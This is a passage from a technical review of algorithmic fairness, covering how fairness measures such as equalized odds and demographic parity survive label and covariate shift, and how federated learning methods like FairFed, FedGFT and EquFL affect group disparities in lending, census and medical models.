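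Predictive parity survives label shift exactly when the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups, because the odds of repayment among approved applicants are TPR/FPR times the group's base-rate odds. If the base rate in the main example had fallen to 0.2 in group a as well, the PPV would have dropped from 80% to 50% in both groups, leaving no gap. A gap of zero means that approvals are equally reliable for both groups, but it doesn't measure how reliable they are.

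On synthetic data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every shift size, while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also used census, court and medical records, but created the shifts themselves by changing each group's base rate while keeping P(X ∣ Y, G) fixed. Their experiments confirm the formulas but don't measure how often real populations change this way.

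### The same result between clients

If the three banks' applicants differ only by label shift, the equalized odds gap is identical at every bank and overall. Repayers from a given group have the same distribution of features everywhere, so the model's true positive rate for that group is the same at each bank. The group's overall rate is a weighted mean of these equal rates, so it is also the same. The false positive rate is equal across banks and overall for the same reason, since defaulters from a given group also have the same distribution of features everywhere. This measure therefore cannot reverse as in the college example, however unevenly the groups are spread over the banks.

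For example, suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% for group a and 80% for group b, and a false positive rate of 20% for both, at every bank. The equal opportunity gap is then 10 points at every bank. At a bank where 80% of group a and 50% of group b would repay, the model approves 76% of group a and 50% of group b, so the demographic parity gap is 26 points. At a bank where half of each group would repay, it approves 55% of group a and 50% of group b, so the gap is 5 points.

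The result requires all banks to use the same model and threshold. If group b's true positive rate still differs between two banks by more than chance would explain, the label shift assumption does not hold for those banks.

This argument also applies when the environments are demographic groups instead of clients. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) observes that, in this case, a score that is robust to a generalized form of label shift satisfies equalized odds. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* reaches a similar conclusion about models that do not use group membership. If borrowers who repay have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do borrowers who default, any such model has equal error rates across the groups. Even a very inaccurate model would then satisfy equalized odds, so satisfying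 it is not evidence that the model is good.

### When the mix of applicants changes

Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants' features changes, but people with the same features repay at the same rate as before. Suppose group b has three kinds of applicants, and the model's score for each kind equals its true chance of repayment. The bank approves applicants who score above 0.5.

| Score | Decision | Share of group b before | Share of group b after |
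|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Refuse | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | Approve | 25% | 45% |
| 0.9 | Approve | 25% | 5% |

Group b's approval rate stays at 50%, and its scores stay calibrated because each is still the correct probability. But most of its approved applicants now come from the riskier of the two approved kinds, so the PPV falls from 75% to 63%. The true positive rate falls from 78.9% to 75.9%, and the false positive rate rises from 23.8% to 31.6%. If the groups were alike at first and group a has not changed, the model now violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. Average error in group b rises from 22.5% to 28.5%, although the error rate at each score is unchanged.

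The approval rate stayed the same only because the applicants who changed from one kind to another would have been approved as either kind. If the same 20% of the group had moved from a score of 0.9 to 0.2, the approval rate would have fallen to 30%. Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds is guaranteed to keep its value under covariate shift.

Calibration survived because the scores were the true probabilities for each kind of applicant. Many calibrated scores instead average over applicants with different chances of repaying. If half of the people who score 0.6 have a 40% chance of repaying and the other half have an 80% chance, the score is correct on average. But if those with a 40% chance grow to three quarters of the people with that score, only 50% of the people with that score repay. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic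 fairness* makes the same distinction in comparing groups: covariate shift preserves the meaning of an optimal model's scores, but not necessarily of any other model's.

The base rate in this example falls from 47.5% to 41.5%. A bank that tracked only base rates might conclude that label shift had occurred and that its equalized odds result still held. To check for label shift, it would have to compare repayers' features before and after the change, and do the same for defaulters.

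### Which measures survive which shifts

In the following table, "holds" means that the gap (or the loss, for minimax fairness) keeps its value for any fixed model, and "can change" means that this is not guaranteed.

| Measure | Only group proportions change | Label shift | Covariate shift | Only P(Y ∣ X, G) changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Holds | Can change | Can change | Holds |
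| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Holds | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| Predictive parity | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Calibration within groups | Holds | Can change | Holds if scores are true probabilities given X and G | Can change |
| Worst group's loss (minimax) | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Every entry in the first column is "holds" because each measure is computed within groups, and only the groups' proportions have changed. The overall approval rate does change, and *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this to redefine demographic parity. If the model approves 80% of group a and 40% of group b, the overall rate falls steadily from 80% to 40% as group b's share of applicants grows from 0% to 100%. The overall rate stays constant only if both groups have the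 same approval rate. The demographic parity gap is therefore the largest change in the overall rate that new group proportions can cause.

In a federation, group proportions can also change because one client grows faster than the others. The local gaps then stay the same, but the global gap may change because the growth alters how each group's members are distributed across clients.

Demographic parity is marked "holds" in the last column, but it can hold even when the model's decisions become much less accurate. Suppose the three kinds of applicant in group b return to their original shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, but rents rise, so people who score 0.6 now repay 30% of the time and people who score 0.9 repay 60% of the time. Their features have not changed, so the model gives them the same scores and still approves half of the group, which leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged. Yet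 the PPV falls from 75% to 45%, meaning that most of the group's approved borrowers will default, and the false positive rate rises from 23.8% to 40.7%.

Demographic parity requires no repayment records, so a bank can check it on the day it makes its decisions. For the same reason, the check would miss this change. The bank would discover the change only when loans began to fail, and only if it compared repayment by group.

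### How far a gap can move

When a gap can change, the next question is by how much. Chen and colleagues derived worst-case bounds for someone who knows roughly how large a shift will be but not what form it will take. For two groups under label shift, the bound on demographic parity is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|,

where B_g is the largest possible change in group g's base rate. In the label-shift example, one base rate moves by 0.3 and the slope is 0.6, so the bound is 18 points, exactly the gap that appeared. If both base rates could move by 0.3, the bound would be 36 points. The gap would reach that only if they moved in opposite directions, and it would stay at zero if they moved together. Because a more accurate model has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, Chen and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will transfer.

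The bound for covariate shift uses the ratio of new to old frequencies, ω_g(x) = P_new(x ∣ g) / P_old(x ∣ g):

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g √( β_g(1 − β_g) · Var(ω_g) ),

where β_g is the group's approval rate before the shift and the variance is over the old data. It follows from the fact that the change in a group's approval rate is the covariance between ω_g and the model's decision, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The term β(1 − β) is largest at one half, so a group with an approval rate near 50% is the most exposed.

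In the covariate-shift example, the ratios are 1, 1.8 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.32. The bound therefore allows a gap of up to 28 points, but the actual gap was zero. The bound is larger because it must cover the worst shift of that size, in which the change in frequencies moves as much of the population as possible across the approval threshold.

To bound the equal opportunity gap under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest true positive rate each group could reach, then take the largest possible difference between groups. Under label shift, equal opportunity and equalized odds need no bound because their values don't change.

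They tested the bounds on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were women and men. In some comparisons, they applied a state's 2014 model to the same state in 2018, and in others they applied it to another state in the same year.

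They first scored how much each variable had shifted, to see which kind of shift the data resembled. Over time, the income label scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01, which they interpreted as approximate label shift. Between states, the label scored about 0.0001, race scored 0.255, and class of worker and weekly hours scored about 0.03, which they interpreted as approximate covariate shift.

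For the change from 2014 to 2018, the label-shift bound exceeded the actual change in the demographic parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For changes between states, the demographic parity bound was useful at only some thresholds. The equalized odds bound did better. It stayed above the actual change and was closest to it for accurate models.

These results are encouraging for a simple prediction task over four years, but the data fit label shift only approximately. Rising wages, for instance, can move people whose jobs and hours haven't changed above the fixed $50,000 threshold, which is concept drift. A bank also can't add the two bounds together when both kinds of shift occur because, as Chen and colleagues point out, this would require knowing the intermediate distribution, after the first shift and before the second.

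### Two medical models in new populations

Schrouff and colleagues examined two naturally occurring shifts to real populations. In the first, a model identified skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states, then tested it on other cases from the same service and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

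The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian cases. An auditor using only the American cases could reasonably have called the model fair.

To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all of these influence the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then checked whether its own distribution still differed. This separates, for example, a true difference in how common a disease is from one that arises only because the patients in one dataset are older.

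Every part of the data distribution had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three medical conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex. The images also differed among patients with the same condition and demographics. For instance, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States. A compound shift like this meets none of the theory's three conditions, so the failure is to be expected.

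The second model predicted whether patients in intensive care would stay longer than three days, using records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. Someone who compared only the size of the age gap would have wrongly concluded that fairness across age groups had transferred.

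They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds between age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalized odds gap there to 0.00001 and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment made the model less fair, raising the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

This result also shows that the two populations differed by more than label shift, since equalized odds carries over under label shift alone. The tests found differences in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments, but no significant change in how the outcome depended on these. That would make the shift closer to covariate shift, under which equalized odds is not guaranteed to carry over. This reading is tentative because a small sample can hide a real change, and because the records given to the model left out the reason for admission, which Schrouff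 and colleagues consider a main driver of all the other variables.

One remedy is to use only features that satisfy the relevant independence condition, but this would have left no observed features in the intensive-care case.

### Whether real shifts meet the assumptions of newer guarantees

Papers from 2025 and 2026 offer stronger guarantees than the bounds of Chen and colleagues, but each guarantee still assumes that some part of the distribution stays fixed. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) certifies that a fairness gap will stay below a chosen limit for every population within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. In the simplest version, each person's features may move by at most δ, so decisions can change only for people within δ of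 the model's approval boundary.

A sufficient condition for their certificate is

P(within δ of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group) + current gap ≤ limit.

If 2% of applicants are that close to the boundary and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, the first term alone is 20 percentage points. Small groups are therefore the hardest to certify. (For equal opportunity, the shares are of repayers from each group among all applicants.)

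Ehyaei and colleagues allow features to change but not anyone's group or outcome, so group proportions and base rates stay fixed. Their certificate for demographic parity therefore does not cover the label-shift example, however large δ is. The restriction matters less for equalized odds, because the equalized-odds gap depends only on the features of repayers and defaulters in each group. A change in base rates on top of a permitted change in features would not affect it.

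The three recent guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | What may change | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ehyaei and colleagues | P(X ∣ Y, G), up to a set distance | Group proportions and base rates |
| Asiaee and Aryan, for equalized odds | Group proportions and base rates | P(X ∣ Y, G) |
| Taturyan and colleagues, for demographic parity | Group proportions | P(X, Y ∣ G) |

The dermatology shift violates the assumptions in all three rows, because the proportions of the age groups, the frequency of conditions and the images all changed. The census data from 2014 and 2018 come closest to meeting one of the assumptions, the one made by Asiaee and Aryan. The experiments in *From Fragile to Certified* don't establish whether its estimate holds when the population changes. In the main comparison, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from a dataset of home-equity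 credit applications and compared their worst-case estimate with the gap in the full dataset. The estimate usually exceeded that gap, as intended, but the samples all came from the same population.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) states that most real-world shifts are compound rather than simple, but gives no count. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(Y ∣ X) are common in tables of personal data because such tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. For example, a bank's lending records may include an applicant's income but not their rent.

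*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* classifies 26 existing methods. Only three allow for a change in P(Y ∣ X), while 11 handle covariate shift alone.

The right assumption can also depend on what the model predicts. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* used census data to test whether differences in features explained why a model performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. They explained much of the performance gap when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. A bank could not safely reuse an assumption that someone had checked for a different outcome, even for the same people.

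A method may still help in practice where no guarantee applies. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports tests of models that were trained on Californian data to predict public insurance coverage and then applied to data from eight states. Three established fairness methods gave almost the same results as an ordinary classifier in every state. The new method, which controls risk across groups, had the best equal-opportunity ratio between five racial groups in all eight states. When the groups were defined by sex, its predictive performance was the best of the five methods in five states but poor in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage rates were much lower than in the others.

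## How does federated training change disparities between groups?

Joining a federation can make a client's model fairer or less fair, depending on the task and the client. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) treated the fifty US states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, each with 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job.

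They trained the networks in three ways: separately at each client, on the pooled records of all 51 clients, and by federated averaging. They then measured the equalized odds gap at each client, which is the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates, and averaged it over clients and five runs. Every client had the same number of records, so large states could not outweigh small ones. For a further task, predicting age from photographs of celebrities, they divided the photographs among clients at random.

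| Task and groups | Trained alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

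The federated model was 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate on every task than the models trained alone. Its gaps between groups were smaller for health insurance and employment but larger for income and the photographs.

Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training itself introduces bias, because a model trained on the same records pooled together was fairer. Their results support this only for the income data and the photographs. Even for sex in the income data, pooling accounted for 0.031 of the 0.052 increase over training alone, and the remaining 0.021 is less than the standard deviation between pooled runs (0.030). The demographic parity gap is firmer evidence that averaging adds to the disparity. It was 0.167 when clients trained alone, 0.203 with pooled training and 0.217 with federated training, with standard deviations below 0.01.

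Differences between clients may be part of the reason, since the mix of groups varied more from state to state in the income data than in the health and employment data. But this doesn't explain the result for the photographs. They were divided at random, so the clients had similar data, yet the gap was still larger with federated training than with pooled training.

Four alternatives to federated averaging made little difference to the gap between the sexes on the income task, with gaps of 0.199 to 0.203. A fifth, Scaffold, gave a gap of 0.099, but its accuracy of 69.5% was below the 73.8% that clients reached by training alone.

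In another test, on images of skin lesions from four medical centres, federated averaging widened the accuracy gap between the sexes at every centre. At one centre, the gap rose from 6 to 13 points, while pooling the data left it at 6. Accuracy also fell by 6 to 18 points at every centre, so these gaps come from a poorly trained model.

### Which clients lose by joining

Joining the federation gave most states an income model that was less fair between the sexes. The gap between the sexes tended to grow in states where the model trained alone had a small gap, and to shrink where that gap was large. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between the gap in a state's own model and the improvement it got from joining.

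That correlation alone does not show that bias spreads from one client to another. Suppose two banks have gaps of 5 and 30 points with their own models, and a shared model has a gap of 20 points at both. The gap grows by 15 points at the first bank and shrinks by 10 at the second, wherever the shared model's gap came from. Whenever a shared model evens out the gaps between clients, those that started with small gaps will tend to see them grow.

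Their test of influence is better evidence. In every round t, they recomputed the average without client i's update and checked how the gap at client j changed:

influence of i on j = Σₜ (gap at j without i's update − gap at j with it).

A negative total means client i's updates made the model less fair for client j. The clients with the largest gaps when trained alone had the most negative influence on the others, and those with the smallest gaps had a positive influence. The test leaves a client out of one average at a time, so it does not show what would happen if the federation trained without that client from the start.

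The same pattern appeared within single rounds. Local training at the least biased client reduced the gap, and averaging then undid the reduction. At the most biased client, local training increased the gap and averaging then reduced it.

### How a few parameters carry the bias

Chang and Shokri traced the income model's bias to the 104 of its 1,792 parameters that act directly on the input for a person's sex. The larger these parameters are, the more the prediction depends on sex. During local training, biased clients enlarged them and the least biased client shrank them. Averaging then passed part of the enlargement on to every client.

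They also estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. On average, the sex input pushed predictions towards high income for men and away from it for women, while the other inputs contributed about equally for both. Pooled training gradually reduced the model's dependence on sex. In federated training, the dependence barely changed after 100 rounds and stayed well above the pooled level.

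To test the explanation, they multiplied the 104 parameters of the finished federated model by a constant and left the rest alone.

| Multiplier | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

In a control test, rescaling the other parameters in the same layer had little effect on the gap. Together, the results show that this model's gap depends on its use of the sex input. They are weaker evidence about federated averaging, because shrinking the parameters for the sex input is close to deleting that input, which could also reduce the gap of a model trained on pooled data.

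Many lenders may not use sex or race as an input. A model can then pick up the same differences from features such as a postcode, and the relevant parameters are harder to find. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related risk: when clients with skewed data and conflicting objectives fine-tune a large pretrained model together, the combined model may have a larger gap between groups than the pretrained model had.

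### Why debiasing at each client works better when clients are alike

The simplest remedy is for each client to debias its own training and for the server to average as usual. One common method, reweighting, gives each training record the weight

P(G=g) · P(Y=y) / P(G=g, Y=y),

where g is the person's group and y the outcome. If repayers from group b are rarer than they would be if group and repayment were independent, each of them counts for more. In the weighted data, both groups repay at the same rate.

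On Chang and Shokri's income data, reweighting reduced the average gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.045 when each state calculated the weights from its own records, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Models trained alone had a gap of 0.146. Global weights, calculated from all the states' records, gave a gap of 0.044. The gap between races stayed at about 0.52 because the weights balanced only the sexes. Reweighting by race reduced it to 0.367 with local weights and 0.353 with global ones.

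Local weights can also leave a disparity completely uncorrected. Suppose two banks have the same number of borrowers. At the first, 90% of borrowers are in group a, and 80% of each group repays. At the second, 10% are in group a, and 40% of each group repays. Group and repayment are independent within each bank, so every local weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But in the combined data, 76% of group a and 44% of group b repay. Global weights would correct for this by counting each repayer from group b about 1.36 times.

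Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, proved that the problem is not specific to reweighting. In their idealised analysis, each client limits its own demographic parity gap, and federated averaging finds the most accurate model that respects all the limits. For some populations in which group proportions differ between clients, no choice of local limits produces demographic parity overall, although fair training on pooled data would. In their experiment with the census dataset Adult, split between two dissimilar clients, the overall demographic parity gap was 0.153 without debiasing, 0.123 with debiasing at each client and 0.010 with fair training on pooled data.

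To study how the effect grows, researchers usually use a Dirichlet partition to control how different the clients are. For each group, *FairFed* randomly draws one share per client from a Dirichlet distribution, with the shares adding up to 1, and distributes the group's records accordingly. The distribution's parameter α controls how even the shares are, and a small α makes the clients very different. With five clients, each receives 20% of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points when α is 0.1, 6 points when α is 10 and a quarter of a point when α is 5,000.

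The next table gives the global equal opportunity gap between women and men on Adult. A negative number means the model correctly identified a smaller share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.176 | −0.179 | −0.180 |
| Best of three local debiasing methods | 0.052 | −0.009 | −0.006 | −0.013 | 0.014 |
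| FairFed with local reweighting | −0.017 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Local debiasing removed nearly all of the gap between men and women until α reached 0.1, when it overcorrected and favoured women by five points. On the court dataset COMPAS, the best local method reduced the racial gap from 0.078 to 0.035 when clients were nearly identical, but only from 0.065 to 0.055 when clients differed more (α = 0.1). These figures are averages of signed gaps over 20 runs. Runs that favoured men can cancel runs that favoured women, so an average near zero does not mean that each run produced a fair model.

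This partition assigns people to clients by group alone, so the women at each client are a random sample of all the women in the data, and likewise for men. A given model would therefore have the same gap at every client as overall, apart from chance differences, and the reversal in the college example could not occur. A likelier reason for the weaker results at α = 0.1 is that some clients had too few women or too few men for debiasing.

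Real clients differ in more ways than this. In *FairFed*'s experiment on all 1.66 million income records from the 51 census regions, local reweighting slightly widened the gap between white and non-white people, from 0.062 to 0.066.

### Remedies that coordinate the clients

Four methods try to correct the global gap by changing what the server does or what it sends to the clients. As tested, none of them limits the gap at any individual client.

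| Method | Measures it can target | What clients provide besides model updates |
|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Equal opportunity or demographic parity | Fairness and accuracy figures, which the server sees only as totals |
| FedFB | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Losses by group and outcome; totals are enough |
| FedGFT | Demographic parity, equal opportunity and others whose denominators don't depend on the model | Group counts and approval statistics; totals are enough |
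| EquFL | Equalized odds, demographic parity or predictive parity | Nothing |

**FairFed** changes how much each client counts in the average. Each client first debiases its own training in any way it likes. Training starts with the usual weights, based on numbers of records, and each round then goes as follows:

1. Each client k measures the gap Fₖ of the current model on its own data.
2. The clients calculate the global gap F through secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of their contributions.
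3. Each client calculates its mismatch Δₖ = |F − Fₖ|. If it has no qualified people from one of the groups, Fₖ is undefined, and it uses the difference between its accuracy and the overall accuracy instead.
4. Its weight changes by −β(Δₖ − average Δ), where β sets the strength of the correction.
5. The server averages the clients' models with the new weights.

The rule is based on the idea that clients whose gap is close to the global gap are the most useful for correcting it. Suppose the global gap is 10 points and the three banks, with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, have gaps of 9, 12 and 30 points. The mismatches are 1, 2 and 20 points. With β = 0.1, the smallest bank's weight falls from 0.02 to below 0.008 in one round, so the bank with the largest gap loses most of its influence on the shared model. With β = 1, the default in the experiments, its weight would become negative, since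 the formula sets no lower limit. A bank with no gap would also lose weight if the global gap were large, because the rule favors gaps close to the global one, even over smaller gaps.

With the 51 census regions, FairFed reduced the gap from 0.062 to 0.050 with almost no loss of accuracy. In a study of stress among hospital staff, with day nurses, night nurses and nursing assistants as the three clients, it reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.199 to 0.004. But its accuracy in that study was only 55.6%, compared with about 53% for always predicting "not stressed".

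Later tests of FairFed gave mixed results. In *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025), FairFed reduced the average gap across four clients from 0.061 to 0.031 with α = 0.5. In *When the Server Steps In*, it reduced the equalized odds gap between the sexes by 20% when predicting income but by only 5% when predicting employment, where accuracy dropped from 71% to 60%.

**FedFB**, Zeng and colleagues' method, reweights people instead of clients. The server adds up the losses for each combination of group and outcome, decides which combinations need more weight, and sends the new weights to every client. This imitates fair training on pooled data. In the Adult experiment, FedFB reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.153 to 0.028, while accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.4%.

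**FedGFT** adds a penalty for the global gap to the training objective. Wang and colleagues rely on their theorem that, for suitable measures, the global gap is a sum of client contributions. The method has four steps:

1. Clients report how many people they have in each group (or, for equal opportunity, how many qualified people). The server adds these up to get the global denominators.
2. In each round, the server uses the clients' statistics to calculate the global gap and its direction, and sends the result out with the model.
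3. Each client trains to minimise Lₖ + λ·C·Fₖ. Here Lₖ is its prediction loss, Fₖ its contribution to the global gap, and λ the strength of the penalty. C is the same for every client and carries the gap's direction.
4. The server averages the models as usual.

The penalty uses the model's scores instead of its decisions because approval jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which provides no useful gradient for training.

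In the college example, a penalty that targets only the global gap pushes both departments to admit more women and fewer men, because women's overall admission rate is 48 percentage points below men's. This may create a gap within each department, where there was none before.

Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT on Adult with ten clients. They used α to vary outcomes as well as groups between clients, so their values of α are not comparable with those in *FairFed*. The global equal opportunity gaps between white and non-white people, in percentage points, were:

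| | α = 0.5 | α = 5 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Local reweighting | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| FairFed | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| FedGFT | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

FedGFT's accuracy stayed within half a point of federated averaging's, while FairFed's fell to an average of 68% at α = 0.5 and varied widely between runs. Local reweighting made equal opportunity worse even when the clients were nearly identical, probably because it makes group and outcome independent, which suits demographic parity. It did reduce the demographic parity gap, from 4.7 to 2.9 points at α = 100.

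The advantage was smaller for recognising smiles in photographs. At α = 0.5, FedGFT reduced the demographic parity gap from 14.7 to 8.1 points, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%. For equal opportunity, local reweighting did slightly better than FedGFT at all three values of α.

**EquFL**, from *When the Server Steps In* (2026), leaves the clients' training unchanged. The server makes the correction by itself:

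1. During the first half of training, it saves the shared model after each round.
2. It then constructs 1,000 synthetic records, including the sensitive attribute. It adjusts them until training on them from one saved model leads close to a later saved model, so that they imitate the effect of the clients' real data.
3. In each remaining round, it calculates on the synthetic records which change to the model would most reduce the chosen gap. For equalized odds, it uses the difference in average loss between groups with the same outcome.
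4. It adds this change, the calibrated update, to the clients' combined update.

Clients share only what federated averaging already requires, but synthetic records that imitate their data may still raise privacy concerns. Clients can add noise to their updates to protect privacy. The strongest noise tested raised EquFL's equalized odds gap on the income task from 0.034 to 0.046, which is still below the 0.061 of ordinary federated averaging without noise. The same noise reduced the accuracy of federated averaging from 74.9% to 69.6%.

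The income results, which again cover 51 census regions and measure gaps between the sexes, show the downside of the correction. One comparison method replaced the calibrated update with random numbers.

| | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.061 | 74.9% |
| FairFed | 0.049 | 75.3% |
| Random updates (uniform) | 0.045 | 72.2% |
| FedFB | 0.041 | 74.2% |
| EquFL | 0.034 | 70.8% |

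EquFL had the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. Random updates also reduced the gap by 27%, which suggests that some of EquFL's improvement may come from making the model less accurate. But random updates drawn from a different distribution widened the gap, so the loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. EquFL lost less accuracy on the other census tasks. For employment, it reduced the gap from 0.026 to 0.021 and lowered accuracy by half a point. For income and race, the gap fell from 0.340 to 0.298.

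Reducing the gap on one fairness measure can widen the gap on another. When EquFL targeted equalized odds on the income task, the demographic parity gap also fell by a third, but the predictive parity gap rose by 22%. A version that combined separate updates for several measures reduced the gaps on all of those measures, with an equalized odds gap of 0.036.

The paper proves that EquFL converges to the same optimal model as federated averaging and presents this as a guarantee that accuracy will not suffer. But that model would also have the same gap between groups, so training to full convergence would erase the improvement in fairness. The proof assumes that the correction fades over time, whereas the experiments kept it at full strength.

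## Can one model be fair both to each client's population and to everyone together?

A model can always be fair at both levels. If it approves everyone, it has no demographic parity or equalized odds gap at any client or overall. The harder question is how much accuracy a federation must give up to get a model that is fair at both levels and still useful. For demographic parity, the task is to find the decision rule that

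maximises P(Ŷ = Y)

subject to |P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=a) − P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=b)| ≤ ε₀

and |P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=a, K=k) − P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=b, K=k)| ≤ εₖ for every client k.

K is the client, ε₀ is the largest global gap the federation accepts, and εₖ is the largest gap it accepts at client k. A federation of three banks therefore has four limits, one global and one for each bank. For equal opportunity, the probabilities in the limits are also conditional on Y = 1.

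Each limit only removes decision rules from the options, so the best remaining rule may be as accurate as the previous best but can't be more accurate.

The college with two departments shows how the limits interact. The perfect model admits exactly the qualified applicants, who make up 20% of the applicants to department A (90 women and 10 men) and 80% of those to department B (10 women and 90 men).

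| Requirement (demographic parity) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| No gap in either department | 100% |
| No gap across the college | 76% |
| No gap at either level, rules may differ by department | 70% |
| No gap at either level, one rule for both departments | 50% |

Closing the perfect model's 48-point gap across the college requires changing at least 48 of its 200 decisions, for example by admitting 48 unqualified women. Every change is an error, and together the changes open a gap of at least 27 points in one of the departments.

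The departments must admit the same share of applicants to have no gap between women and men within each department or overall, because most women apply to one department and most men to the other. Raising A's admission rate from 20% and lowering B's from 80% until they are equal causes 60 errors. If both rates are 50%, A admits all its qualified applicants and 37.5% of its unqualified ones, while B admits 62.5% of its qualified applicants and no unqualified ones.

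A rule that ignores the department can't do this. Because A has few qualified applicants and B has many, such a rule produces equal admission rates only if it gives qualified and unqualified applicants the same chance, which makes it a lottery that is right half the time.

The price depends on the fairness measure. Under equal opportunity, the perfect model meets every limit at no cost.

### Adjusting decisions after training

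*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) solves the joint problem after ordinary federated averaging has finished. For equalized odds, the method starts from the shares of correct predictions for each outcome, group and client. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these shares, and the fairness gaps are differences between them or between their weighted averages. The objective and the limits on the gaps are therefore linear.

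The difficulty lies in describing which combinations of shares a rule can reach. These combinations form a convex set, so in principle a standard solver could find the best one, but the work of computing the set grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Duan and colleagues instead use a smaller set with flat sides. It contains only mixtures of the trained model's decision and fixed answers such as "approve" or "refuse". This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve quickly:

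1. Each client calculates how common each combination of group and outcome is in its data, and how often the model predicts it correctly. It sends these figures to the server. (It can add noise for privacy, which tends to leave larger gaps.)
2. The server solves the linear program and sends each client its target shares.
3. The client calculates how often to follow the model and how often to give a fixed answer instead.

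For group b at the small bank, the resulting rule might follow the model's prediction 85% of the time and, the other 15%, approve the applicant whatever the model predicts. A similar linear program finds a rule for demographic parity.

If the model's scores are the true probabilities, solving the exact convex problem loses as little accuracy as possible. The linear program covers only some of the possible rules, so it may lose more accuracy than necessary.

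Duan and colleagues tested three tasks and set every limit they imposed to 0.01. On the census dataset Adult, the two clients were people with and without a doctorate. For public health insurance, the clients were the fifty US states. For skin images with four diagnostic classes, the clients were five age groups. Local gaps in the table are averages over clients.

| Task, measure and groups | Limits | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
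|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity, sex | None | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
| | Local | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% |
| | Global | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| | Both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
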